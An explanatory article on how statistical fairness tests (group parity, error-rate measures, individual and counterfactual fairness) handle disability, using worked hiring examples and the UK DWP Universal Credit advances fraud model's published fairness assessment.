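# Statistical fairness tests applied to disability

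## What does it mean to treat similar disabled and non-disabled people alike?

Statistical fairness tests check whether a system that makes decisions about people treats some of them unfairly. The system might be a recruiter, a bank's lending rules or a piece of software. A test compares people who are alike in the respects that matter for the decision but differ in a characteristic such as race, sex or disability. If their outcomes differ and nothing relevant explains the difference, the system fails. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, noted that researchers had already found gender, racial and age discrimination in machine-learning models, but that the literature had not yet explored disability. She wrote the paper partly to fill that gap.

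The tests rest on the principle of treating like cases alike, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) traces to Plato and Aristotle. The entry notes that this principle offers little to people at the bottom of an unequal society. Only equals had a claim to equal treatment. Because the prevailing view held that slaves, non-citizens and the poor were inferior, they counted as unlike cases, and excluding them did not violate the principle.

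The maxim that like cases should be treated alike does very little until someone settles what counts as alike. Without a criterion for likeness, the legal scholar Schauer writes in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, it is "a largely useless tautology". Johnson and Jordan (2025) disagree that it is empty. In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, they formalize the maxim and derive two principles from it, Aristotle's proportionality and Ronald Dworkin's integrity (roughly, the demand that a legal system's decisions form one coherent scheme). But on their analysis, the maxim as it stands settles far more cases than anyone would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable.

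Suppose a bank turns down a Black applicant and accepts a white applicant with a higher income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two ways to read the case. The difference in income may make the applicants unlike, so that treating them differently is no evidence of unfairness. Or income may partly constitute race in that society, in which case the applicants may be alike after all. Disability makes this problem harder, because it often changes how a person does the thing that the decision-maker is measuring.

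*What is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett and Keyes, 2019) gives an easily applied version of the usual fairness test for disability. Under this test, a system is unfair if it produces different outcomes for similar cases that differ only in the presence of disability. Bennett and Keyes think justice requires more than this.

### Learning from examples

Many of these systems are machine-learning models, whose rules nobody writes by hand. A developer collects records of past cases, called training examples. Each one pairs facts about a person (the features, such as a test result or years of experience) with a known outcome (the label, such as whether the person did well in the job). A learning algorithm then looks for a formula that turns the features into scores as close as possible to the labels. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes one simple method,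 which squares the gap between score and label for each example and picks the formula with the smallest total. With unlimited data, the ideal score for a person would be the proportion of people with exactly the same features who had the good outcome. The system then gives the interview or the loan to anyone whose score is above a threshold.

A model can't be fairer than the labels it learns from. If college recruiters systematically overlook applications from disabled students, as in one of Trewin's examples, a model trained on their decisions will do the same. Because training minimizes the total error across all examples, a pattern that holds for 995 people in a thousand will usually shape the model far more than one that holds for the other five.

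Trewin separates two questions that discussions of "AI fairness" tend to treat as one. The first is whether a system works equally well for everyone. Trewin calls this algorithmic fairness, which is confusing because the phrase is also the usual name for the whole field. It is the main worry with software that handles speech, writing or gestures. In 2018 there was only anecdotal evidence that speech recognition made very many errors with deaf speakers, but people with speech impairments often could not use such systems at all. The second question, allocative fairness, is whether a system fairly distributes something that people want. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) makes much the same distinction, between systems that may not work properly for disabled people and systems that may actively discriminate against them.

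### What counts as a disability

A test that looks for cases "differing only in disability" needs a definition of disability, and there are rival definitions. On the medical model, disability is a pathological state of a person's body or mind that limits what the person can do. On the social model, the limits come from a society that organises itself without regard to people with certain bodies and minds. In the classic statement of the social model, from 1976, the British Union of the Physically Impaired against Segregation used "impairment" for the bodily condition and "disability" for the disadvantage that society imposes on top of it.

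Few people hold either model in its extreme form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* uses the extremes mainly to map the possible positions. Critics of the strong social model argue that it understates the disadvantage caused by impairment itself. For example, making a building accessible does not relieve chronic pain.

Most legal definitions of disability combine an impairment with an accompanying limitation. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers people with a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits one or more life activities, and Britain's Disability Discrimination Act had the same two parts. How the two parts relate is contested. The preamble to the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, which dates from 2006 and came into force in 2008, attributes disability to "the interaction between persons with impairments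 and attitudinal and environmental barriers". For example, a blind person may be at a serious disadvantage on one website and at almost none on another. Trewin adopts this account and describes disability as a mismatch between the available infrastructure and a person's needs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the social model, in one version or another, the dominant paradigm in legislation and the social sciences. But *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) describes the medical model as still the predominant working definition in disability policy, employment and medical practice across much of the global North. Both could well be true. A diagnosis is easier to record in a database than an interaction with barriers, so an agency can endorse the social model and still rely on medical records.

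Who counts as disabled depends on whether disability is defined by diagnosis or by the barriers a person meets. Newman-Griffis and colleagues imagine someone with a diagnosis of chronic pain who, with the right medication and support, meets few obstacles. Another person has severe arthritis and surroundings that demand a lot of mobility, but no diagnosis that meets the official criteria. A yes/no field that records qualifying diagnoses would mark the person with chronic pain as disabled and the person with arthritis as non-disabled. If barriers are what matter, any fairness test that relies on this field puts both people in the wrong group.

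The Convention also raises a problem for the like-cases principle itself. Its definition of discrimination includes denying reasonable accommodation, meaning a change to a task, rule or setting that removes a disabled person's disadvantage without undue burden. An employer can therefore discriminate by treating everyone exactly the same. In its *General comment on equality and non-discrimination* (2018), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives the example of a job interview on the second floor of a building with no lift. A candidate with restricted mobility is allowed to attend like anyone else but is still in an unequal position. In the Committee's view, treating people in similar situations similarly may help combat stereotypes and prejudice, but equality requires both ignoring differences and acknowledging them, and the like-cases principle provides no way to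 acknowledge them. Binns and Kirkham go further in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People with Disabilities?* (2021), arguing that disability law is different enough to require an approach to AI fairness fundamentally unlike the one for other protected characteristics.

### A hiring example

Trewin's running example is a job posting that draws 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled. Everyone takes an online test of their knowledge of the field. An AI system uses the test results, CVs and application letters to suggest 20 people for interview. Five of the applicants use assistive technology, such as screen magnifiers or screen readers, which read a screen aloud or send its contents to a braille display. If the test is not fully accessible, these five may take much longer to complete it. A system that treats long response times as a sign of weak knowledge could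 then exclude all five without anyone knowing that they are disabled.

Trewin gives no scoring formula, so this one is invented for illustration. It leaves out the CVs and letters to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The test has 50 questions. Applicants earn one point for each correct answer and lose 0.2 points for each minute over 40. The cut-off for an interview is 42 points. Two applicants each get 45 questions right.

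| Applicant | Correct answers | Minutes | Time penalty | Score | Interview? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistive technology | 45 | 40 | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| Screen reader | 45 | 70 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 39 | No |

At that pace the screen-reader user would need 48 correct answers to get an interview. The other applicant could have managed with 42.

As far as anyone can tell, the two applicants have identical knowledge of the job domain, which is what the test is meant to measure, but their scores are six points apart. An employer who takes the scores at face value can sincerely maintain that it treated like cases alike, since it interviewed everyone who scored 42 or more and nobody else. Its position would be stronger if the job itself demanded speed. The dispute is over why one applicant needs an extra 30 minutes. On the medical model, the extra time is due to the applicant's eyesight. On the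 social model, it is due to the choices of whoever built the test, and on the Convention's account, it is due to the two together. A better-built test might reduce the time the applicant needs from 70 minutes to 50 with no change in anyone's eyesight, which would raise the score to 43, enough for an interview.

Trewin's two questions are also hard to separate here. The test works worse with a screen reader, and candidates who use one can miss out on an interview because the shortlist is based on the test.

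There are three main ways to turn the complaint into a formal test. Group fairness requires some rate to be equal for disabled and non-disabled people. If that is the interview rate, and 20 of 1,000 applicants get interviews, then about one of the 50 disabled applicants should get one. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar outcomes, so the result here depends almost entirely on whether minutes count towards similarity. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's outcome would have been the same if their disability status, and everything it causes, such as the extra half-hour, had been different.

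### Why deleting the disability field does not help

A simpler approach is to keep the system from knowing who is disabled. This is usually called fairness through unawareness, and it fits what already happens in hiring, where many job seekers don't mention a disability in a first application and the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids prospective employers to ask about one. Trewin grants that it can work in some situations. If a recruiter would reject anyone who ticks the disability box, removing the box protects disabled applicants.

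Removing the disability field does not help the screen-reader user, because the disadvantage comes from counting minutes. The invented rule uses only correct answers and minutes, so the score is 45 − 6 = 39 whether the employer fills in the field, leaves it blank or deletes it.

A model that learns its own formula may do no better. Suppose, with more invented numbers, that an employer trains one on past recruits, 100 of whom took 70 minutes over the test. Five of those used screen readers, and four of the five were good at the job (80%), because their slowness on the test had little to do with what they knew. Of the other 95, only 38 were good at the job (40%). If time is the model's only input, the most accurate score it can give anyone who took 70 minutes is 42%, the proportion for the whole hundred. With a threshold of one half, it rejects them all. If the model also had a field for screen-reader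 use, it could score screen-reader users who took 70 minutes at 80% and accept them.

Five people are far too few to trust, and including the disability field can also do harm. If the labels had come from prejudiced recruiters, a model with the field could learn to mark disabled applicants down directly. Deleting the field may not prevent this. As Barocas and colleagues explain, many features that are each slightly related to a sensitive attribute can together predict it with high accuracy. A whole browsing history, for example, is much better evidence of someone's gender than a visit to one website. If a developer removes an attribute that a model was using, retraining will tend to produce effectively the same model, with a substitute drawn from the remaining features. For disability, the substitute might combine a slow test with a gap in employment and a few phrases from a cover letter.

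A system can produce unequal results even when it does not use the sensitive field. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It bases its predictions on answers to a series of questions and does not use race. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long argument over whether that gap made the tool unfair.

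Deleting disability data also makes the system harder to check. An employer without that data can still check whether two applicants with 45 correct answers got the same result because, as Trewin points out, comparing similar individuals doesn't require knowing which of them is disabled. But the employer can't count how many of the 50 disabled applicants reached the shortlist.

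## How do group measures define unfairness?

Suppose the employer does know which 50 of its 1,000 applicants are disabled. It can then calculate the same rate for the disabled applicants and for everyone else, and compare the two. All group measures of fairness work this way. They differ in which rate they compare, so a system can pass one measure and fail another.

### Selection rates

The simplest comparison uses the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome:

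selection rate = people selected ÷ people in the group

Equal selection rates (many researchers say "statistical parity") means that

Pr(selected | disabled) = Pr(selected | non-disabled)

where Pr stands for probability and the bar means "given that the person is". The employer is interviewing 20 of 1,000 applicants, or 2%. One disabled interviewee gives 1 ÷ 50 = 2% for disabled applicants and 19 ÷ 950 = 2% for the rest, so the rates match.

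Real rates seldom match exactly, so testers need to decide how large a gap matters. They usually divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's to get the discrimination ratio, which is 1 when the rates are equal. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a warning of discrimination. The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to police hiring discrimination by race, sex and ethnic group. The Guidelines explicitly exclude disability, so testers who apply the rule to disabled applicants are using it outside its original scope.

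It is also a clumsy tool for a shortlist of 20:

| Disabled interviewees | Rate, disabled | Rate, non-disabled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| 2 | 4% | 1.9% | 2.1 |

No shortlist here can produce a ratio of 0.7 or 0.9. The employer passes the fairness test if it interviews at least one disabled applicant and fails if it interviews none, even though choosing interviewees at random would leave out all 50 disabled applicants about 35% of the time. The employer could also pass by interviewing one disabled applicant who took the hiring test without assistive technology, which would not help the five who needed it.

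Trewin calls requiring equal selection rates an affirmative action policy and points out that it doesn't guarantee the employer the most qualified candidates. It also doesn't guarantee disabled applicants fair consideration, because an employer could choose 19 people carefully, add one disabled applicant at random, and still pass the test.

### Qualifications and mistakes

One response is to compare only people with the same qualifications:

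Pr(selected | disabled, qualified) = Pr(selected | non-disabled, qualified)

Suppose 100 applicants answered at least 45 questions correctly, 10 of them disabled, and the employer draws its whole shortlist from these 100. Parity among them requires interviewing two of the disabled applicants and 18 of the others (2 ÷ 10 = 18 ÷ 90 = 20%), whereas parity in plain selection rates required only one disabled interviewee. The result depends heavily on who counts as qualified. If that means scoring 42 after the time penalty, the screen-reader user is excluded before the comparison starts.

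Other measures compare the system's predictions with the truth. The Alan Turing Institute's *Statistical Fairness* starts from a table with four boxes. Adapted to hiring, it looks like this:

| | System selects | System rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the job | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Can't do the job | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from the counts in the boxes.

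| Rate | Formula | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) ÷ everyone | Share of the group who can do the job |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | Chance of an interview for someone who can do the job |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Chance of an interview for someone who can't |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Share of interviewees who can do the job |

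A tester might require equal true-positive rates, so that disabled and non-disabled people who can do the job have the same chance of an interview. A stricter test, equal error rates, also requires equal false-positive rates. Overall accuracy is a poor measure to compare when one answer is rare. In the Institute's example, two of 100 patients have a disease, and a model that labels everybody healthy is 98% accurate but misses both.

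The Institute quotes a rule of thumb from the researchers Ruf and Detyniecki. When a positive prediction leads to punishment, fairness usually depends on precision, because the main concern is people the system wrongly flags. When it leads to help, the true-positive rate matters more, because the main concern is people who miss out. Hiring is closer to help, but few employers can calculate a true-positive rate because they rarely find out whether the people they turned down could have done the job.

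Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. Calibration means that people with a score of 70% turn out to be able to do the job 70% of the time, and the group version requires this of disabled and non-disabled people separately:

Pr(can do the job | score s, disabled) = Pr(can do the job | score s, non-disabled) = s

The hypothetical model that learned only from test times fails the calibration requirement. It gave everyone who took 70 minutes the same score, which was far too low for screen reader users and slightly too high for the others. When a model gives a yes or no instead of a score, the closest equivalent to calibration is equal precision.

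### Errors in speech recognition

Software that transcribes speech usually has no scarce prize to hand out, and the obvious thing to compare is how often it gets words wrong. Developers take a correct transcript of N words and count how many of them the system replaced with other words (S) or left out (D), plus any extra words it inserted (I):

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

gap = word error rate for disabled speakers − word error rate for non-disabled speakers

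A speech recognition system might make 5 mistakes per 100 words for most people and 30 for speakers with dysarthria, a condition that affects the muscles used in speech. The gap between the groups would be 25 percentage points. If one in 100 speakers in the developer's test set had dysarthria, and everyone spoke the same number of words, the average error rate would be 5.25%, which is too close to 5% to suggest a problem.

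Guo and colleagues warn that word error rate may not capture what a system is like to use, particularly for people who can't check its output. Someone who is profoundly deaf, for example, has to trust the captions. If the software drops "not" from "do not take these together", the error rate for the sentence is 20%, the same as if it had dropped "these".

Guo and colleagues note that speech recognition can exclude people who can't speak at all. The gap also leaves these people out, because they produce no transcript to score. A developer could close the gap by making the system worse for the group it serves better, so both error rates need to be published with it.

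### Why the measures conflict

An employer might hope to satisfy every measure at once. If the base rates differ, it almost certainly can't, however good its intentions.

Take a group of n people with base rate p. Of these, p × n can do the job, and the system selects TPR × p × n of them. Those are the true positives. From the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p) × n people who can't do the job gives the false-positive rate:

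FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true-positive rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the system never selects anyone unsuitable or never selects anyone suitable.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about the reoffending tool COMPAS. COMPAS had similar precision for Black and white defendants, but the recorded reoffending rate was higher for Black defendants, so the error rates were unequal. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. If a score is calibrated in both groups, its average can't be equal across the groups both for people who have the property and for people who lack it, unless the base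 rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

As a numerical example of the conflict, suppose 1,000 disabled and 1,000 non-disabled people apply for jobs. The base rate is 40% among non-disabled applicants and 20% among disabled applicants. The system has a precision of 0.8 and a true-positive rate of 0.6 for both groups.

| | Non-disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the job | 400 | 200 |
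| Can do the job and get an interview | 240 | 120 |
| Can't do the job | 600 | 800 |
| Can't do the job but get an interview | 60 | 30 |
| Precision | 240 ÷ 300 = 80% | 120 ÷ 150 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% | 30 ÷ 800 = 3.75% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 15% |

Disabled and non-disabled applicants who can do the job have the same 60% chance of an interview, and an interviewer has no reason to expect less of a disabled candidate. But among applicants who can't do the job, disabled people are much less likely to get an interview. Overall, disabled applicants get interviews at half the rate of non-disabled applicants, which clearly fails the four-fifths rule.

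The employer could raise the false-positive rate for disabled applicants to 10% without changing their true-positive rate. It would then interview 120 disabled people who can do the job and 80 who can't, and precision for disabled interviewees would fall to 60%. A strong disabled candidate would then face interviewers who have learned that two in five disabled interviewees are unsuitable, compared with one in five other interviewees.

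Alternatively, the employer could keep precision at 80% for everyone and bring the non-disabled false-positive rate down to 3.75%. The equation then gives a true-positive rate of 22.5% for non-disabled applicants, so most of the suitable ones who would have had an interview lose it. (Raising the disabled rate to 10% at the same precision would take a true-positive rate of 160%.)

The conflict matters more in fraud detection than in hiring, because a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion instead of benefiting an applicant. With the same numbers, the system would flag 10% of innocent people in the group with more fraud and 3.75% in the other.

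### Is the base rate real?

The arithmetic treats 40% and 20% as facts about the applicants. If they are, requiring equal selection rates looks like a mistake, and Trewin objects that the requirement can't accommodate genuine differences between groups. Suppose a job involves climbing ladders, and fewer of the disabled applicants can do that even with every reasonable accommodation. To equalize the rates, an employer would have to hire people who can't do the job or turn away people who can.

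The usual reply is that a measured base rate may reflect barriers. Suppose the employer counts people as able to do the job if they pass its online test, and 10 of the 50 disabled applicants (20%) pass, compared with 40% of everyone else. If another 10 would have passed an accessible version, the true base rate is 40% for both groups, and the test caused the measured difference. Trewin's example of recruiters who overlook disabled students supports this reply, because the recruiters' records would contain too few examples of disabled people succeeding.

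Measures based on errors can't detect this problem because they treat the records as correct. A model that perfectly predicted the results of the inaccessible test would have a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero for both groups, and would still exclude the same ten people. Selection rates would reveal the gap because they don't depend on the records.

The reply doesn't show that every gap comes from a barrier. Comparing selection rates seems more useful as a warning than treating equal rates as a target. A large gap is a reason to examine both the test and the job before accepting the difference as genuine.

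### A fraud model in the British benefits system

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has applied group measures to a model it uses on benefit claimants. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Within about 18 months after DWP began taking these requests online, there were some 100,000 suspected frauds worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to a 2020 audit cited in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). DWP introduced the model in 2021.

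*Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record DWP published in December 2025, describes a model trained on the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. According to the record, high-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee also receives some control cases and doesn't see risk ratings or know which requests the model referred. DWP withheld the model's architecture and most details of its data, saying they could help fraudsters.

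DWP's fairness analysis of February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in what happened to them afterwards. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, but DWP had redacted the details. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* points out that readers couldn't tell whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly singled out. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* maintains that the model discriminated against disabled people, but gives no figures. DWP saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. It said it had expected some disparity by disability because disabled people already had a higher rate of Universal Credit payments.

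The department published actual figures in July 2025, in a fairness assessment titled DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Its analysts took all the requests that the model had scored between April 2024 and March 2025, kept one at random for each claimant, and calculated two ratios for each group:

referral ratio = share of the group's requests that the model flagged ÷ the same share for the comparison group

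correct-referral ratio = share of the group's flagged requests that staff then declined ÷ the same share for the comparison group

The referral ratio compares selection rates, though here being selected is a disadvantage. The correct-referral ratio compares precision. DWP used the group with the most requests as the comparison group. It checked each ratio for statistical significance and also applied a two-sided version of the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 is "notable".

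This time DWP did not analyse disability itself, because too few of the high-risk group had answered the optional question about it. DWP analyses a protected characteristic only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants have answered. The analysts looked instead at answers to a question on the claim form, "Do you have any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions?" Because people may declare illnesses that fall outside the legal definition of disability, DWP warns against drawing any conclusion about disabled claimants from the results. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* nevertheless describes reported illness as a proxy for disability. The question does mention disabilities, so the answers probably carry some information about disabled people, but how much is unknown.

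| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |

The model flagged claimants who had reported an illness much less often than it flagged other claimants, and staff were less likely to decline their requests when it did flag them. DWP counts this as a good outcome because both rates are lower than those for other claimants, and so differ in the same direction. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often, but those flags were not correct more often. DWP treats this as an inconsistency that calls for retraining the model.

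This is a strange way to read the figures. Suppose that 20% of the flagged requests from people with no reported illness were fraudulent. With a ratio of 0.55, the share for people who had reported an illness would be 11%, so 89 of every 100 flagged requests from them would have been wrongly flagged, compared with 80 in the other group. Judged by precision, the model works worse for people who report an illness and about equally well for non-UK nationals, which is the opposite of what DWP concluded.

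DWP says consistent ratios suggest that the model refers each group in line with the amount of fraud in it. But if referrals were exactly proportional to the fraud that staff confirmed, the correct-referral ratio would be 1. For claimants with a reported illness, it was 0.55. Compared with everyone else, their referral rate was 0.37 times as high, while their confirmed fraud per request was 0.37 × 0.55 = 0.20 times as high.

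None of this proves that the model disadvantages ill people. A group with few very high scores tends to have lower precision even if the score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, and the assessment does not report calibration. Claimants who reported an illness were also referred at a low rate, so the honest ones were less likely to be flagged than honest claimants who didn't report one, unless nearly 80% of the flagged requests in the comparison group were fraudulent. That seems very unlikely, because DWP puts fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £800 million it advanced that year, and rates the model as about three times better than a random control sample at finding fraud. On these figures, ill claimants probably avoided many checks because of the model, but a larger share of the checks they did face were pointless.

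A referral counts as "correct" if an employee declines the request. If an employee turned down an honest person whose illness had kept them from producing evidence, the case would count as detected fraud in the statistics and could become training data for the next version of the model.

DWP's case for keeping the model rests largely on its safeguards. A person makes every decision, and a refusal doesn't automatically end a claimant's Universal Credit claim or stop them from applying again. People whose flagged requests are approved typically wait one extra day for the money. Computer Weekly asked the department about automation bias, the tendency to trust whatever a computer suggests, and got no reply. Hiding the model's rating from staff partly addresses this problem. Given these safeguards and the model's record of finding fraud, DWP considers it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep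 using the model.

The model's benefits look modest. Trendall reports that DWP estimates it directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department would not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. In evidence to Parliament quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International argued that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this as an excuse. The criticism seems fair for disability, because DWP's 70% rule prevents the test as long as too few flagged claimants answer the equality questions.

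DWP promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has since released DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated July 2026, about an assessment of the model's effectiveness. In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and for the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), included no rates and stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation".

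The following month, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the department was testing a model to help choose which existing claims to review, with staff again making the decisions. Big Brother Watch expects these reviews to reach more than two million people by the end of the decade.

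## How do tests that change only disability work?

Equal selection rates across groups don't show whether disability affected one person's result. The screen-reader user who scored 39 wants to know whether someone with the same knowledge and no disability would have got the interview. To find out, a tester can compare the applicant with a similar real person, a copy of the applicant's record with one field changed, or an imagined version of the applicant who isn't disabled.

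### Similar people, similar outcomes

Individual fairness got its standard mathematical form from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They start from a similarity metric, a rule that gives every pair of people a distance. Zero means that the two are alike for the task at hand, and 1 means that they are as different as can be. A system is fair if, for every pair x and y,

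D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two people, M(x) is the system's probability of each possible outcome for person x, and D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. When the outcome is yes or no, the simplest D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may then differ by at most 10 percentage points.

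A lottery that gave all 1,000 applicants the same 2% chance would satisfy the condition under any metric, since D would always be zero. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat fairness as a constraint on an employer pursuing its own goals. The employer picks the system with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition.

Hard cut-offs do badly under this definition. An applicant who scores 42 is certain to get an interview and one who scores 41.8 is certain not to, so D is 1, even though they may differ by only a minute. Suppose the employer replaces its cut-off with a weighted lottery, in which a score of 42 gives a 10% chance of an interview and each point above or below that adds or subtracts two percentage points. The applicant without assistive technology, who scored 45, has a 16% chance, and the screen-reader user, who scored 39, has a 4% chance. Whether this gap of 0.12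 is unfair depends on the metric.

| Metric | Distance between the applicants | Gap in chances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 per correct answer | 0 | 0.12 | Fails |
| 0.02 per point of the final score | 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 | 0.12 | Passes |

The second metric includes the time penalty. The lottery passes under this metric for every possible pair of applicants because both use the same formula. An employer that measures similarity with its own scores is checking the scores against themselves. Trewin warns that attributes affected by disability, such as test-taking time, can easily bias a metric. But the metric she sketches for the job posting uses "test scores", which would introduce the same bias if they include a time penalty.

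Including time in the metric also weakens the link with group fairness. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition guarantees equal selection rates only when two groups are close under the metric, which roughly means that a tester could match each member of one group with a similar member of the other. If screen-reader users knew as much as everyone else but took 30 minutes longer, the second metric would place them 0.12 away from their matches, and their selection rate could be 12 points lower without violating the condition.

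The outcome therefore depends heavily on who chooses the metric. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organization would propose it. They admit that justifying access to such a metric is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) cites an alternative from the researcher Ilvento that uses a human arbiter. An arbiter who has never watched anyone use a screen reader might well judge the two applicants to be different.

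Dwork and colleagues also allow for adjusted metrics, and mention that some college admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups. Adding six points to the screen-reader user's score would put the two applicants at distance zero. But someone would first have to decide that the six points reflect the test and not the applicant, and individual fairness provides no way to decide that.

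### Flipping the label

A label-flip test takes one person's record, changes only the field that records disability, and runs the system again. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the altered record as a hypothetical version of the same individual, identical in all non-sensitive characteristics. Some researchers require the two predictions to be equal, or nearly so:

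f(x, disabled) ≈ f(x, non-disabled)

A developer can run the test on every record in a database, without needing a second person to compare or data on anyone's outcomes.

Flipping the disability label on the screen-reader user's record leaves the correct answers and the minutes unchanged, so the score stays at 39 and the system passes. A system with no disability field passes automatically, because there is nothing to flip. The test does catch direct use of the label, such as a model that takes three points off anyone who ticks the box.

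A test that changes only disability can also fail the better of two systems. In the earlier example of a model trained on past recruits, adding a field for screen-reader use raised a slow screen-reader user's score from 42% to 80%. Changing only that field lowers the score to 40%, so the model with the field fails the test. The model without the field passes, even though it rejects everyone who took 70 minutes.

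### Recomputing what disability causes

Counterfactual fairness deals with this by changing disability status and everything that follows from it. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the system's decision, A is the protected attribute (here, disability status), X stands for the other observed facts about the person, and U stands for background factors that nothing else in the model causes. The arrow means "set to". Both sides describe the same person, whose actual status is a and whose other observed facts are x. The left side is the chance of decision y with the person's actual status, and the right side is the chance if the status had been a′. The two chances must be equal for every decision y and every status a′ the person could have had.

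To calculate the right-hand side, the tester needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a person comes about. A small one will do for the hiring test:

minutes = 40 + personal pace + 30 (if the applicant uses a screen reader)

score = correct answers − 0.2 × (minutes over 40)

The calculation then has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

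1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what the tester observed. The screen-reader user took 70 minutes, of which the model attributes 30 to the screen reader, so their personal pace adds 70 − 40 − 30 = 0 minutes. They know enough to answer 45 questions.
2. Action: change the status to "no screen reader".
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream, keeping the background factors. The time falls to 40 minutes, the penalty disappears, and the score is 45.

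| | Screen-reader user | Other applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 39 | 45 |
| Score with only the label flipped | 39 | 45 |
| Score with test time recomputed | 45 | 39 |

With the original cut-off of 42, the screen-reader user gains an interview in the third row and the other applicant loses one, so the system fails the test for both.

The result depends on the 30 minutes in the first equation. Suppose the tester attributes only 10 of them to the screen reader and thinks the applicant works slowly and would have taken the other 20 anyway. The recomputed time is then 60 minutes and the score is 41. The applicant still gets no interview, so the system passes. It fails if the tester attributes at least 15 minutes to the screen reader. The employer can measure how much longer screen-reader users take on average, but it can't observe how long this applicant would have taken without one.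 Kusner and colleagues write that the equations are generally unfalsifiable even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They recommend treating any such model as provisional.

The employer could pass most directly by using only facts that disability doesn't affect. It could count correct answers and ignore the time taken, provided that using a screen reader hasn't also lowered the applicant's score, as it would if a question relied on an unlabelled diagram. The other way is to estimate the extra time and subtract it, which requires knowing who uses a screen reader. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance, in which people of one race buy more red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. Aggressive drivers also like red cars, so an insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges people of that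 race. An insurer that also uses race can separate the two reasons for buying a red car, and in a simple linear model this makes its prices counterfactually fair.

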